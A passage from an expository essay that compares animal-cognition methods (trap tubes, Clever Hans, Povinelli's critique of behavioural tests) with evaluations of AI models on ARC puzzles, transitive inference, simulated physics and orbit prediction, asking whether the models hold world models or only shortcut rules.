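1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%,

so a single bird passing a single tube would mean very little. The chance that at least one of them passes both is

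1 − (1 − 0.05²)⁷ ≈ 1.7%.

If the threshold for each tube were 2.5%, the figure would be about 0.4%. A fixed preference for one kind of trap wouldn't have helped, because the right choice in tube C was wrong in tube D. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the female's success.

That still leaves explanations other than understanding. The bird may have quickly learned to solve the new tubes during the tests, or used some rule that nobody thought of. Marta Halina has since offered an associative account of the rooks' behaviour, and Povinelli doubts that any transfer test of this kind could show that an animal has an idea of gravity. The experimenters themselves called the result only "suggestive evidence" of sophisticated physical cognition, and acknowledged that the bird might have abstracted a rule without understanding any unobservable force.

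One bird's success is also limited evidence about rooks in general. If this rook really worked out tubes C and D from how the traps functioned, then a rook's brain is capable of it, but the six failures give no support to the idea that rooks usually think this way. *And you thought bird brains was an insult*, the University of Cambridge's news item on the study, went further and credited "these birds" with the capacity for more sophisticated cognition. When Tebbich and colleagues gave seven rooks the original single-trap tube, three solved it, but none of the three passed the two-trap transfer tests that followed.

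The six failures are hard to interpret because, as Martin-Ordas and Call point out, plugs and a change in the tube's height are new to an animal, and novelty alone might impair its performance. They wanted a control that changed only the hole. Their false trap hung below the tube exactly as the real one did, but no opening connected it to the tube. They tested it on eight apes that had already solved the version with a working trap.

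As a group, the apes still avoided the false trap more often than chance. Four avoided it on 78% to 92% of trials. The other four avoided it on 50% to 67%, which was not reliably different from chance, although two of them were close to the borderline. The four avoiders then got a tube with a black rectangle painted where the trap had been, and they didn't reliably avoid it, so they weren't just avoiding a dark shape in a familiar place. But this control has the same difficulty as before, as Martin-Ordas and Call acknowledge. The food came out whichever way an ape moved it, so the apes lost nothing by avoiding the false trap.

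Rooks tested with tubes C and D lost the food if they chose wrongly, but they had to cope with unfamiliar parts. The false trap presented the apes with nothing unfamiliar, but it also gave them no reason to change their habits.

### The same problem in a different apparatus

Changing the whole apparatus is a more demanding test. If an animal knows that moving food falls into holes, it should be able to use that knowledge wherever there is a hole. New Caledonian crows did this with the trap table. Martin-Ordas and colleagues tested 20 great apes for a similar ability, using a trap tube and a platform shaped like an upside-down U.

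On the platform, the food started in the middle of the top section, with a trap on one side. The ape had to use a stick to move the food to the other side, then down that arm of the platform until it was within reach. The tube, unlike the early ones, was wide enough for an ape to rake the food toward itself as well as push it away. Each ape had 36 trials on each task, except for one gorilla that had slightly fewer on the tube, and half of the apes began with the platform.

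Twelve apes solved the platform and eight solved the tube. Five solved both. If success on one task had nothing to do with success on the other, the expected number would be

20 × (12/20) × (8/20) = 4.8,

so knowing that an ape had solved one task was no help in guessing whether it had solved the other. The correlation between scores was 0.13. With only 20 apes this is a rough estimate, and the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. Still, Martin-Ordas and colleagues had predicted a positive relationship and found no evidence of one.

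The researchers considered three explanations for the apes' failure to transfer. The apes might have learned a separate association for each apparatus, without any causal knowledge. They might have had causal knowledge that they could express only through certain actions. In an earlier experiment, apes that solved a tube when they could rake or push failed when they could only push. Or they might have understood each trap but failed to draw the analogy between the two problems. A successful transfer would have counted against a separate rule for each task. The failure doesn't establish that the apes had such rules, because all three explanations predict it.

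Later evidence makes the first explanation less convincing as a full account. Martin-Ordas and Call compared scores across four trap tasks, including one without tools. Apes that did well on a trap table also tended to do well on the tube (a correlation of 0.42) and on the tool-free task (0.49). Scores on the platform had correlations close to zero with scores on the other three tasks. The false-trap test also gave a hint of more general knowledge. The five apes that had solved both the tube and the platform avoided the false trap on an average of 64% of trials, compared with 85% for the three that had solved only the tube. These groups are small, but the difference would be unexpected if the apes had learned only a set of unrelated habits.

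### Testing the control

A control condition excludes the rules its designers had in mind, and perhaps a few others by luck. Moving the trap excluded a rule about distance, but not a rule for staying away from traps. Adding another trap excluded that rule, but not one about black discs. No experiment can exclude every rule someone might propose later. It can only reduce the number of reasonably simple rules that fit all the results, so a claim of causal understanding should come with a list of the rules the experimenters tested against.

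The control also needs to be tried on subjects that definitely have the ability. Biologists routinely do this with a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result if the test works. Nobody did it for the inverted tube until the Redlands experiments, more than a decade after the first capuchin study, and people failed. A similar check helps with the string task in which Seed and colleagues showed the gap only on a lid. No ape solved that task. Three of six children aged six and a half solved it even when they met it first, but the other three presumably also knew that a broken string won't pull anything. So solving the lid task may be informative, but failing it is no sign that someone doesn't understand strings.

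Animal researchers can't be sure in advance which chimpanzees understand traps, so they have to use people as their positive control and hope the comparison is fair. AI researchers can build a positive control, such as a program that calculates orbits from masses and distances. They could then write a second program that only extends curves, and check whether a proposed test for a model of gravity distinguishes the two. If it doesn't, there is little point in giving the test to a network whose workings nobody knows.

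## What happens when AI systems are tested with the methods of animal research?

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for tapping a hoof to do arithmetic, tell the time and name the composers of pieces of music. Observers suspected the trainer was signalling the answers, but the horse could perform with the trainer absent, and a 1904 inquiry concluded that its abilities were genuine.

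The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried two other controls. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, questioners' expressions changed slightly when it was time for Hans to stop tapping. Even Pfungst gave the answers away while trying not to.

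Removing the trainer had excluded only one source of signals. Pfungst's controls worked because the answer to a sum doesn't depend on what the questioner knows, so a horse that could calculate would have passed them.

AI systems also reach right answers through unintended cues. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. In one of its puzzles, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer, but the rule it stated was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest.

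A colour can be "second smallest" only because AI models usually receive these grids as digits, each standing for a colour. The designers meant the digits to be arbitrary, but they had unintentionally supplied a cue, as Hans's questioners did.

### Principles borrowed from animal research

Rane and colleagues propose five principles, the first of which is to design controls as an adversary would. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to pick the same one from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose rather than a general rule of matching.

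The second principle is to vary the stimuli. When Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques could judge the number of shapes in a display, they needed seven sets of displays, because keeping the total area of the shapes constant made the size of each shape a cue to their number. The third principle is to study what kinds of errors a subject makes, as well as how many.

The fourth principle is to keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey, but less often as the pups grow. Researchers call this "functional" teaching, which leaves open whether the adults represent what a pup knows. Rane and colleagues suggest also using "functional" to describe the ability of a chatbot that passes tests of reasoning about other minds. The last principle is to fit the test to the subject, so that unrelated demands don't hide an ability.

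Mitchell's six principles overlap with these but include two useful additions. Researchers should be wary of their own instincts, because what looks like a smile on a monkey is a sign of terror, and it is easy to misread a fluent chatbot in similar ways. They should also value replications and negative results.

In Mitchell's example, a 2007 study, human infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. The experimenters had run controls for simpler preferences, such as liking upward motion. But in 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene, a difference the first team had missed. When the second group moved the bounce to the pushing scene, infants preferred the pusher. The first team's lead author disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories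 found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell considers this kind of exchange between research groups too rare in AI.

### Transitive inference

Rane and colleagues ran two transitive-inference experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, a prompt gave the order of neighbouring items in a list of seven, and the model had to compare every possible pair. The lists contained animals in their true order of size, animals in reverse order, or random strings of characters. The wording also varied between "bigger" and the symbol ">".

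The second experiment copied a standard task for animals. Seven neutral words had a hidden order from A to G. On each trial, GPT-4o chose between two of them and was told only whether the choice was correct. It saw each of the six neighbouring pairs ten times and learned them within three to five trials. The test then used new pairs such as B and F. It left out A, which had always been correct, and G, which had always been wrong, because a subject could get pairs containing either word right without any idea of an order.

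| Task | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short lists of letters | 100% |
| Animals in true order | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Learning from feedback, new pairs | 40% (chance is 50%) |

Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability for transitive inference, but their first experiment seems to support a more favorable reading. If the model had ignored the prompt and relied on the animals' real sizes, it would have scored close to zero on the list that reversed them. If it had used only the prompt, it should have done about as well as it did with random strings. It scored 78%, which is much closer to its score with random strings and roughly what one would expect if it had relied on real sizes 15% of the time. The reversed list therefore rules out reliance on real sizes as the main explanation for the model's answers, but also shows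 that they had some influence.

The failure in the second experiment is harder to interpret because the feedback never established that the words had an order. A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C only if the relation is transitive, which it isn't in rock, paper, scissors. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this point about their own version of the task in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. They take a network's answers to new pairs to show its inductive bias, the kind of solution it tends to learn when the data allow several.

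Researchers trained small transformers on neighbouring pairs from a list of seven images. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the network could store it in its weights, and it judged new pairs correctly more often than chance. In another version, the order changed with every sequence, so the network had to read it from the input. It then did well on pairs that appeared in the input but showed no transitive inference on new ones. Tests of the network's internal parts confirmed that it was finding the matching pair and copying the answer.

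The network with the fixed order had arranged the images along something like a line. Suppose it gives each item a number *r* and picks the item with the larger number. If *r*(A) > *r*(B) and *r*(B) > *r*(C), then *r*(A) > *r*(C) follows without further reasoning. Items far apart on the line also have numbers that differ more, so small errors are less likely to reverse the answer. This would explain why the network did better on distant pairs, as humans, pigeons and macaques do.

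GPT-4o may have been matching and copying in the feedback task, though nobody examined its internal states to check. Prompts could sometimes help larger language models do better. Geerts and colleagues gave seven models ordering problems and told them to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle. All but the smallest model did better with the line.

Passing the feedback task wouldn't have settled whether the network was reasoning, either. Allen (2006) describes how some researchers take animals' success at the task as direct evidence of reasoning, while others explain it by conditioning. Even pigeons don't all solve it the same way. According to Drake University's *relational learning* page, damage to the hippocampus impaired only the pigeons that weren't relying on how strongly each item had been linked to reward. Testing with new pairs can distinguish copying from ranking, but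 it can't show how an animal or a network formed its ranking.

### Right grids and wrong rules

In the most direct search for a Clever Hans effect in reasoning models, researchers asked the models to state their rules. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave 480 ConceptARC problems to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When o3 received the grids as digits and could use a programming tool, it got 76% of the grids right, while people, who saw the grids as pictures, got 73%. Team members then judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the examples, or wrong.

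According to Mitchell, a member of the team, when the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the paper, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Another 19% of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify, and the 90% figure leaves these out. If all of them were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human share of such rules would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

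The gap is probably real, because the models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often, while people's mentioned objects and shapes. It is less certain that the gap reflects a difference in reasoning, because people given digits might have found the same shortcuts, as Beger and colleagues acknowledge. Stated rules are also self-reports, though the models' rules agreed with the grids they produced in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

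Those models date from the first half of 2025. Newer ones score much higher on ARC, so Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) broadened the test in *PotARCin*. For each of 400 public ARC puzzles, a model had to use the rule in five ways: write a program for it, identify which of five examples followed it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid on 84% to 89% of the puzzles, but Gemini passed all five of the other tests on 58% and Claude on 38%. Of two open-weight models, MiniMax M2.5 produced the correct grid more often than Kimi K2.5 (73% versus 63%) but passed all five other tests less often (21% versus 39%). On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

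Some of that fall is arithmetic. A model with an 85% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would pass them all only

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%

of the time. The actual results were better than this kind of calculation predicts from each model's separate scores, because a model that passed one test on a puzzle was likelier to pass the others. There was also a lot of luck in individual results. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both.

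*PotARCin* also reports that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. The useful finding is that models sometimes write a correct program and still get other tests wrong. That finding would be more informative if people had taken the same five tests. For the new puzzles, team members checked only that someone could produce the right grid, and plenty of people who understand a rule couldn't write a program for it.

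A simpler approach is to test a model on several grids for the same puzzle. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles based on the ConceptARC concepts, with ten test grids for each. They tested only open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on 23%.

Requiring ten correct grids out of ten is a strict standard. A solver that knew the rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. But mistakes at that rate wouldn't lower the figure to 23%. Qwen often seems either to have had a rule that worked for only some grids or to have applied the right rule unreliably, though the scores don't show which.

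Mondorf and colleagues got closer to an answer by training a small network on the puzzles. It solved all ten grids on 2% of puzzles with three examples of each rule, and on 58% with 24 examples. This suggests that three examples had left it with partial rules or shortcuts, which more examples ruled out.

### Physical tasks in a simulated arena

Objects in ARC grids have no weight or momentum, so for tests closer to the trap tube, researchers can use the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated three-dimensional arena where an agent moves around to find food. *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* (Voudouris, Cheke and Halina) describes it as a way to run directly comparable experiments on artificial agents, humans and other animals. Its tasks come in ten levels, which start with reaching the food and progress to problems about hidden objects and causes.

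*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) put large language models in the arena and compared them with 59 children and the ten best entrants to an earlier competition. The language models completed some tasks in the first two levels and a few in levels 5, 6 and 8. They never did better than the top competition agents, though they did about as well on four of the harder levels, where both nearly always failed. The children did better than the language models at every level.

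The comparison with the competition agents was a little unfair to the language models, because those agents had trained in the arena, though not on the test tasks. The children had not trained there. But an agent has to steer through the arena as well as understand it, so a low score can come from poor steering or poor understanding. The result is also two years old, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

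### Physics in videos

A system tested on video doesn't have to steer. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. It learned to predict a frame from an earlier one and a few patches of the new frame. They tested it on short scenes in which a hand moved one or two objects. In some scenes one object rested on another, and in others one pushed another along. The network was right nearly 100% of the time in most categories.

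That is impressive for about three months' worth of a child's waking experience, but it is limited evidence about support or force. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting frame was, and the network was shown where the hand would end up. A rule that things touching a moving hand tend to move with it would get many of these predictions right.

Matched pairs are a better safeguard. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes a test called MVP, in which a model answers the same question about two very similar videos whose correct answers are opposite. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that relied on the wording, or on whatever the two videos have in common, would give the same answer twice and get no credit.

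The most thorough controls are in *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026), a study of altered physics. The study used 3,382 simulated videos, some with normal physics and others with changes to gravity, friction, bounciness or other properties, and 15,229 questions about them. A model might have to identify which property had changed, for example, or whether an object would have travelled farther under normal physics. Each question had five versions with identical wording. One had no video. The other four showed frames from either the original video or a re-rendered copy, in the right order or shuffled.

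OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most from the videos. It scored 36.7% from the text alone, 55.9% with the frames in order and 43.8% with them shuffled. So about 12 of the 19 points it gained depended on the order of events, which details in single frames couldn't reveal. Its score fell to 47.8% on the re-rendered copies, so appearance mattered too. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the video added about six points and shuffling didn't lower the score, so the gain didn't come from how things moved over time.

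Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, was far better at recognising normal physics than at identifying a change. When something had changed, it still most often answered that nothing had, even after Zhang and colleagues moved that answer to a different place in the list. GPT-4o had similar but much milder trouble with the reversed animals.

A simple cue-based rule, of the kind Povinelli suspects in chimpanzees, could explain even Sol's success. If a ball falls upward, the rule "upward means gravity has changed" gives the right answer. Sol could usually tell when two videos had the same property altered, but did poorly when only the size of the change differed. Questions about what would have happened under normal physics require more than naming a visible oddity. On those questions, seeing the video helped about half of the models and made the other half do worse.

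### Model or merely robust?

Most of these tests change something that shouldn't matter and count how many answers stay correct. If the score falls, the system was relying at least partly on whatever changed. If the score doesn't fall, the system has a more general rule, but that rule needn't concern causes. In matching experiments like the one with the chimpanzees, pigeons that trained with 24 pictures memorised the answers, while those that trained with several hundred learned a rule that worked for new pictures. Varying the pictures revealed which pigeons had learned a rule, but a rule can still be a heuristic.

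The controls with reversed animals, missing videos and shuffled frames are more informative because each tests whether a model is using the evidence or a particular shortcut. They show that GPT-4o wasn't just reciting facts about animals and that Sol wasn't answering from the question alone. None of them yet shows whether a system has a model of gravity or only a good set of rules about how falling things look.

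Simulations of food-hoarding birds show how hard it can be to infer from behavior how an animal remembers. Some jays remember what they hid, where and when, but researchers disagree about whether they do it by mentally reliving the event. In 2023, Johanni Brea and colleagues simulated one bird that replayed its past and another that only linked places and times to states such as hunger. Both behaved like the real birds in computer versions of the laboratory experiments.

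## Can behaviour alone separate a world model from a set of task-specific rules?

Povinelli thinks experiments on causal understanding always face the problem that Brea's simulated birds illustrate, whatever control conditions researchers add. He reached this view while studying whether chimpanzees know that others can see.

In the 1990s Povinelli's laboratory let chimpanzees beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. When one person faced them and the other had turned away, the chimpanzees chose correctly from the start. When one wore a blindfold over the eyes and the other wore one over the mouth, they begged from both about equally until they had more practice. Povinelli recounts that after a lecture in Boston, a philosopher suggested to him that the chimpanzees wouldn't have shown any understanding of seeing even if they had passed every test. Povinelli had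 no answer then, but he later decided that the philosopher was right and worked out why with his colleague Jennifer Vonk.

### Povinelli's argument

Povinelli now applies the argument to weight, force and gravity as well. For weight, it goes roughly like this:

1. An animal can reason about an object's weight only if it has perceived some sign of that weight, such as the effort of lifting it.
2. Any test of such reasoning therefore has to give the animal perceptible signs to work from.
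3. So an animal that could pass by reasoning about weight must also have first-order representations of those signs, and these are general enough to cover objects it has never met.
4. Animals can learn, or inherit a tendency to expect, that some perceptible events follow others.
5. A link of this kind between the signs and the outcome is enough to produce the choice that reasoning about weight would produce.
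6. Passing the test is therefore no special evidence of reasoning about weight.

Suppose the animal works out a weight *w* = *h*(*s*) from the signs *s* and then makes the choice *g*(*w*). Its choice, *g*(*h*(*s*)), depends only on *s*, so a single rule *k*, with *k*(*s*) = *g*(*h*(*s*)) for every *s*, would give the same choices without the step of working out a weight. A new control condition only adds another value of *s* for the rule to cover.

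Povinelli applies this to a 2009 experiment in which four New Caledonian crows learned to push down a platform with their beaks to get a worm. When they could no longer reach the platform, two of them dropped stones onto it through a tube. Knowing that contact makes the platform collapse is enough to explain what they did. They may also have understood that a falling stone exerts a force, but a crow with that idea would still have to represent the stone's contact with the platform.

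The first three steps are hard to deny, but the fifth is more doubtful. The rule *k* always exists mathematically, but the animal has to have acquired it. Povinelli answers that animals bring a lifetime of experience and many evolved tendencies to every test. That is plausible for pushing and dropping things, but it is a claim about what particular animals have learned, which logic alone can't establish.

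The argument also seems to apply to people, since a person who picks the lighter of two boxes relies on perceptible signs too. Povinelli accepts part of this, and suspects that people reason about unobservable things less often than they think. When his team interrupted adults 30 times in a day to ask what they were thinking about, the adults reported thoughts about actions more often than thoughts about mental states. He still considers it obvious that humans have higher-order ideas. The best evidence for that is presumably what people say, and speech is behaviour. But he directs the argument at tests in which an animal has to predict what will happen, so it doesn't rule out every kind of behavioural evidence.

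*In Search of Balance*, Buckner's review of Povinelli's 2012 book on weight, objects that the standard is too high even for humans. For example, the spacing between symbols affects how high-scoring undergraduates judge simple algebra problems, but few people would conclude that these students have no concept of equivalence. Buckner prefers a graded notion of understanding weight, in which an animal can have some of the relevant abilities and lack others.

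### How new is a new task?

Researchers usually try to exclude learned rules with a transfer test, which gives the animal a new task. Povinelli and Henley object that such a test relies on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy together. The task must be familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it, but new enough that only higher-order reasoning will solve it. Nobody has a principled measure of either familiarity or novelty, and if the animals fail, researchers can always say that the task was too strange.

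An experiment with seven chimpanzees that had years of practice with hooks and ropes illustrates this. An experimenter laid a rope around a peg on a sliding block that held food. A rope tied into a loop would drag the block whichever side the ape pulled, but an untied rope slid around the peg unless the ape held both ends. The chimpanzees got the food on every trial with the loop. With the untied rope, two succeeded on the first trial and only one on the second. But from the fifth trial on, five of the seven together succeeded on 38 of 40 trials.

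Povinelli and Henley say that first-order reasoning would explain these results and any others they could have obtained. Immediate success could come from earlier experience, since the chimpanzees used ropes and loops in their enclosure every day. Gradual success could come from learning during the test. If they are right, the experiment can't decide between the two accounts, so its results don't support the first-order account either.

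Even an ingenious control can run into this difficulty. In 2018 Robert Lurz and colleagues had a person sit with their back to each chimpanzee. The chimpanzees begged more when they could see the person's face in a mirror than when a photograph of the face was in the same place. Lurz's team argued that the chimpanzees had never been fed by someone whose face they saw only in a mirror, so they must have understood that the person could see them. Povinelli replies that a reflection, unlike a photograph, looks like a real face with depth, so a tendency to beg from faces is enough to explain the result. On this account, a sufficiently lifelike photograph would get as much begging as the mirror.

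For the same reason, Povinelli gives no special weight to success on an animal's first trial. Such success rules out learning during the test, but not learning beforehand. That seems right, but the lack of a measure of novelty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can say how new a task is to a chimpanzee, Povinelli can't show that the chimpanzee's existing categories already covered it.

### Rules stated in advance

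A rule that fits existing results is easy to find, so critics can reasonably ask Povinelli to name the rule before seeing the results. According to Buckner, Povinelli thought the chimpanzees in the balance-beam experiment chose the lower cup because they followed the rule "always search for food below where it was released". Once stated, a rule can be checked against other results, and this one doesn't explain why the chimpanzees no longer chose the lower cup reliably when an experimenter, rather than the hidden food, pushed the beam down.

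To explain the result, Povinelli argued that the experimenter had waited four seconds before pushing, too long for the chimpanzees to see the events as connected. Observers normally have to see two events within about a quarter of a second of each other to perceive one as causing the other. But Buckner points out that this limit comes from research on visible collisions, and the chimpanzees never saw the food touch the cup. Povinelli could keep the rule only by adding the time limit after the result.

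He then tested a prediction of the rule, as his critics would want. His team put a grape in one cup and a lead weight in the other, so the grape was in the higher cup. The chimpanzees kept choosing the lower cup throughout 16 trials, although they repeatedly found lead there. The result supports the rule, because the prediction could have failed, but it isn't conclusive. Buckner notes that the earlier trials had involved only one hidden object. If the chimpanzees assumed this was still true, the lower cup was the sensible choice even if they understood weight.

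Stating rules in advance makes the rule-based account testable. A researcher can write a proposed rule as a short program, run it on every condition before the experiment, and then compare its choices with those of the animal or network. This doesn't answer the argument in general, because a failed prediction eliminates one rule and leaves others.

### One model or many rules

Another reply is that a single idea may explain results that would otherwise need many separate rules. In 2004 Josep Call and colleagues reported that chimpanzees could tell apart several situations in which a person didn't give them food. Call's team argued that without some idea of the person's goals, the chimpanzees would have needed separate past experience of five conditions, some of which were probably new to them. Povinelli replies that this argument underestimates first-order representations because they can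 cover new examples of familiar behaviour.

Suppose an animal can recognise heavy objects by four signs and can use this information in five ways, such as choosing a hammer or bracing itself before lifting. It would need 4 × 5 = 20 separate rules to link each sign to each use. If every sign instead feeds one internal estimate of weight, which then guides every use, the animal needs 4 + 5 = 9 links.

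The two arrangements would also produce different behaviour. Suppose the animal learns in one setting that red boxes are heavy. If it has a single estimate, it can immediately use colour in all five ways, whereas with separate rules it has to learn each use from scratch.

Povinelli's laboratory ran a similar test. Some of its chimpanzees had learned to use an object's colour to put it in a "heavy" or "light" bin before lifting it. The experimenters then let them discover the weights of objects in free play, without training them to sort those objects. The chimpanzees didn't use what they had learned in play to sort the objects into the bins, and Povinelli's team concluded that they had merely linked colours with bins. Buckner suggests that they may have had no reason to do anything else, because colour had been enough to solve the original task.

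If the chimpanzees had transferred what they learned between tasks, that would have been good evidence of a shared internal estimate. But they might have been estimating the effort needed to lift something, which Povinelli considers a first-order matter. Transfer is therefore better evidence against a collection of unconnected rules than against a single perceptual representation that an animal uses for many purposes.

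### Characteristic errors

Two mechanisms can produce the same successes but different mistakes. In signature testing, researchers therefore look for the errors, biases and limits that a particular mechanism should produce, as well as for successes. In 2020, for example, Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor reported three signatures of statistical inference in kea, a New Zealand parrot. The approach has supporters in both animal and AI research.

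Halina argues for signature testing in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022) by showing how much a sophisticated form of associative learning could explain. An animal with unlimited associative learning can link new combinations of stimuli, connect events separated in time, and build associations on top of earlier ones. Its proponents think nearly all vertebrates have it. In their model, the animal constantly predicts what it will sense and learns mainly from errors that it treats as reliable. Barriers reliably stop solid objects but come in many colours, so a rook should learn about solidity more easily than about colour.

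A rook that learned this way could pass all four trap-tube tests in Seed's experiment. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* treats the failures of the other six birds as the greater puzzle. But if an "association" can represent solidity and support in many situations that look different, it is close to what Seed and colleagues call structural knowledge. Halina wants researchers to compare more hypotheses, including mixtures of associative learning and causal reasoning, or an ability to reason about solidity but not gravity, rather than spend their time trying to exclude this kind of association.

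Errors in lifting can be informative. Buckner describes how chimpanzees lift an object with too much force when experimenters have secretly made it lighter. A smooth lift could result from adjustments during the movement, but overshooting shows that the chimpanzee had prepared for a particular weight beforehand.

Buckner also suggests checking whether animals share people's mistakes about motion, such as the belief that a thrown object carries a force that gradually runs out. Shared mistakes would be interesting, but they might come from shared experience, because most things that people or animals push slow down.

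Researchers also need controls to interpret errors. In the rope experiment, most of the chimpanzees began grasping both lengths of the loop, although one was enough. This could mean that they had learned to "grab both" without understanding why only the untied rope required it. But Povinelli and Henley report that pulling only one length of the loop could take extra effort, so an ape that understood both ropes might also have grasped both lengths.

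Strictly speaking, Povinelli's argument still applies to signature testing, because the rule *k* can reproduce any mistake that *h* or *g* produces. But a rule that must match many detailed errors is much harder to invent than one that only has to match successes. A specific model of how the animal processes information can also be wrong in ways that the claim "the animal understands weight" can't.

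### How a network learns something new

Vafa and colleagues study a network's errors by fine-tuning it on a small amount of new information and seeing how it generalises. They call their method an inductive bias probe. It uses only the network's predictions after fine-tuning, whereas ordinary probes use its activations.

The method relies on an idea from the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, if every possible function were equally likely to have generated the data, all learning algorithms would perform equally well on average. An algorithm that learns well from a few examples must therefore have an inductive bias toward some functions. A network that has learned a world model should be biased toward functions that depend on the state of that world.

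One test uses a line with five positions. A sequence starts at position 1, and each move is left (L), right (R) or stay. L isn't allowed at position 1, and R isn't allowed at position 5. The sequences "R" and "R, R, L" both end at position 2. A network is trained to predict the next move from the earlier moves, without being given the position.

Positions 2 and 3 are different states, but all three moves are legal at both. Each legal move is equally likely in the training data, so a network can give the same output at both positions and predict equally well at each. A transformer processes the whole sequence again for each prediction, so it could compute which moves are legal and then discard the exact position.

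Vafa and colleagues then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 examples. They do this 100 times with different labels, each time starting from the original network, and compare its predictions for pairs of sequences. They use two measures:

Respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

Distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Suppose that position 2 has the label 1 and position 3 has the label 0. Three imaginary learners might then make these predictions:

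| What the learner goes by | "R" (position 2) | "R, R, L" (position 2) | "R, R" (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last move | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Which moves are legal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A learner that bases its answers on the last move doesn't respect state, because it treats two routes to the same position differently. A learner that bases its answers on the legal moves respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish positions 2 and 3. A learner that always gave the same answer would also respect state perfectly, so the method needs to measure both whether a learner respects state and whether it distinguishes between states.

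Even an ideal learner gives two positions the same label half the time, because the labels are random. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The learner that goes by legal moves can't tell apart the positions in three of the ten possible pairs: 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. If all pairs were equally common, it would score 1 for respecting state and 0.7 for distinguishing state.

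The real transformer always ranked a legal move first, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running summary from one move to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks did better on shorter lines, which have fewer positions to tell apart.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping positions by their legal moves. The transformer did distinguish positions slightly better when their legal moves differed (0.71) than when they were the same (0.63). But this grouping can't be the whole explanation, because a learner that relied only on it would give the same answers for all sequences that end at the same position. The transformer often gave different answers for such sequences, so its predictions must also have depended on the moves that led there.

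### The orbit experiment

The orbit transformer predicted planets' positions very accurately. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (*R*² above 0.9999). That figure is high partly because planets move only a little between observations, so a better comparison is with a program that repeats the last position. The transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that program's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

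In Newtonian mechanics, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of that state. It often gave similar outputs for very different states, and different outputs for very similar ones.

They also fine-tuned it to output gravitational force. In one version, they gave it the true force vectors for 1% of the observations of the eight planets in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In another, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems. They then looked for a law in its predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers.

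The search gave a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). Three of the five left out distance, although the distance from the sun is the only part of Newton's formula that changes as a planet orbits.

Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A more cautious interpretation is that its predictions followed no simple law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a search for formulas will return one even when no good formula exists.

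For comparison, they built an "oracle" that received the true state. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search could find it. But the oracle had an advantage, because it was given the masses and the transformer had to infer them. A planet's mass is hard to infer because it has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun.

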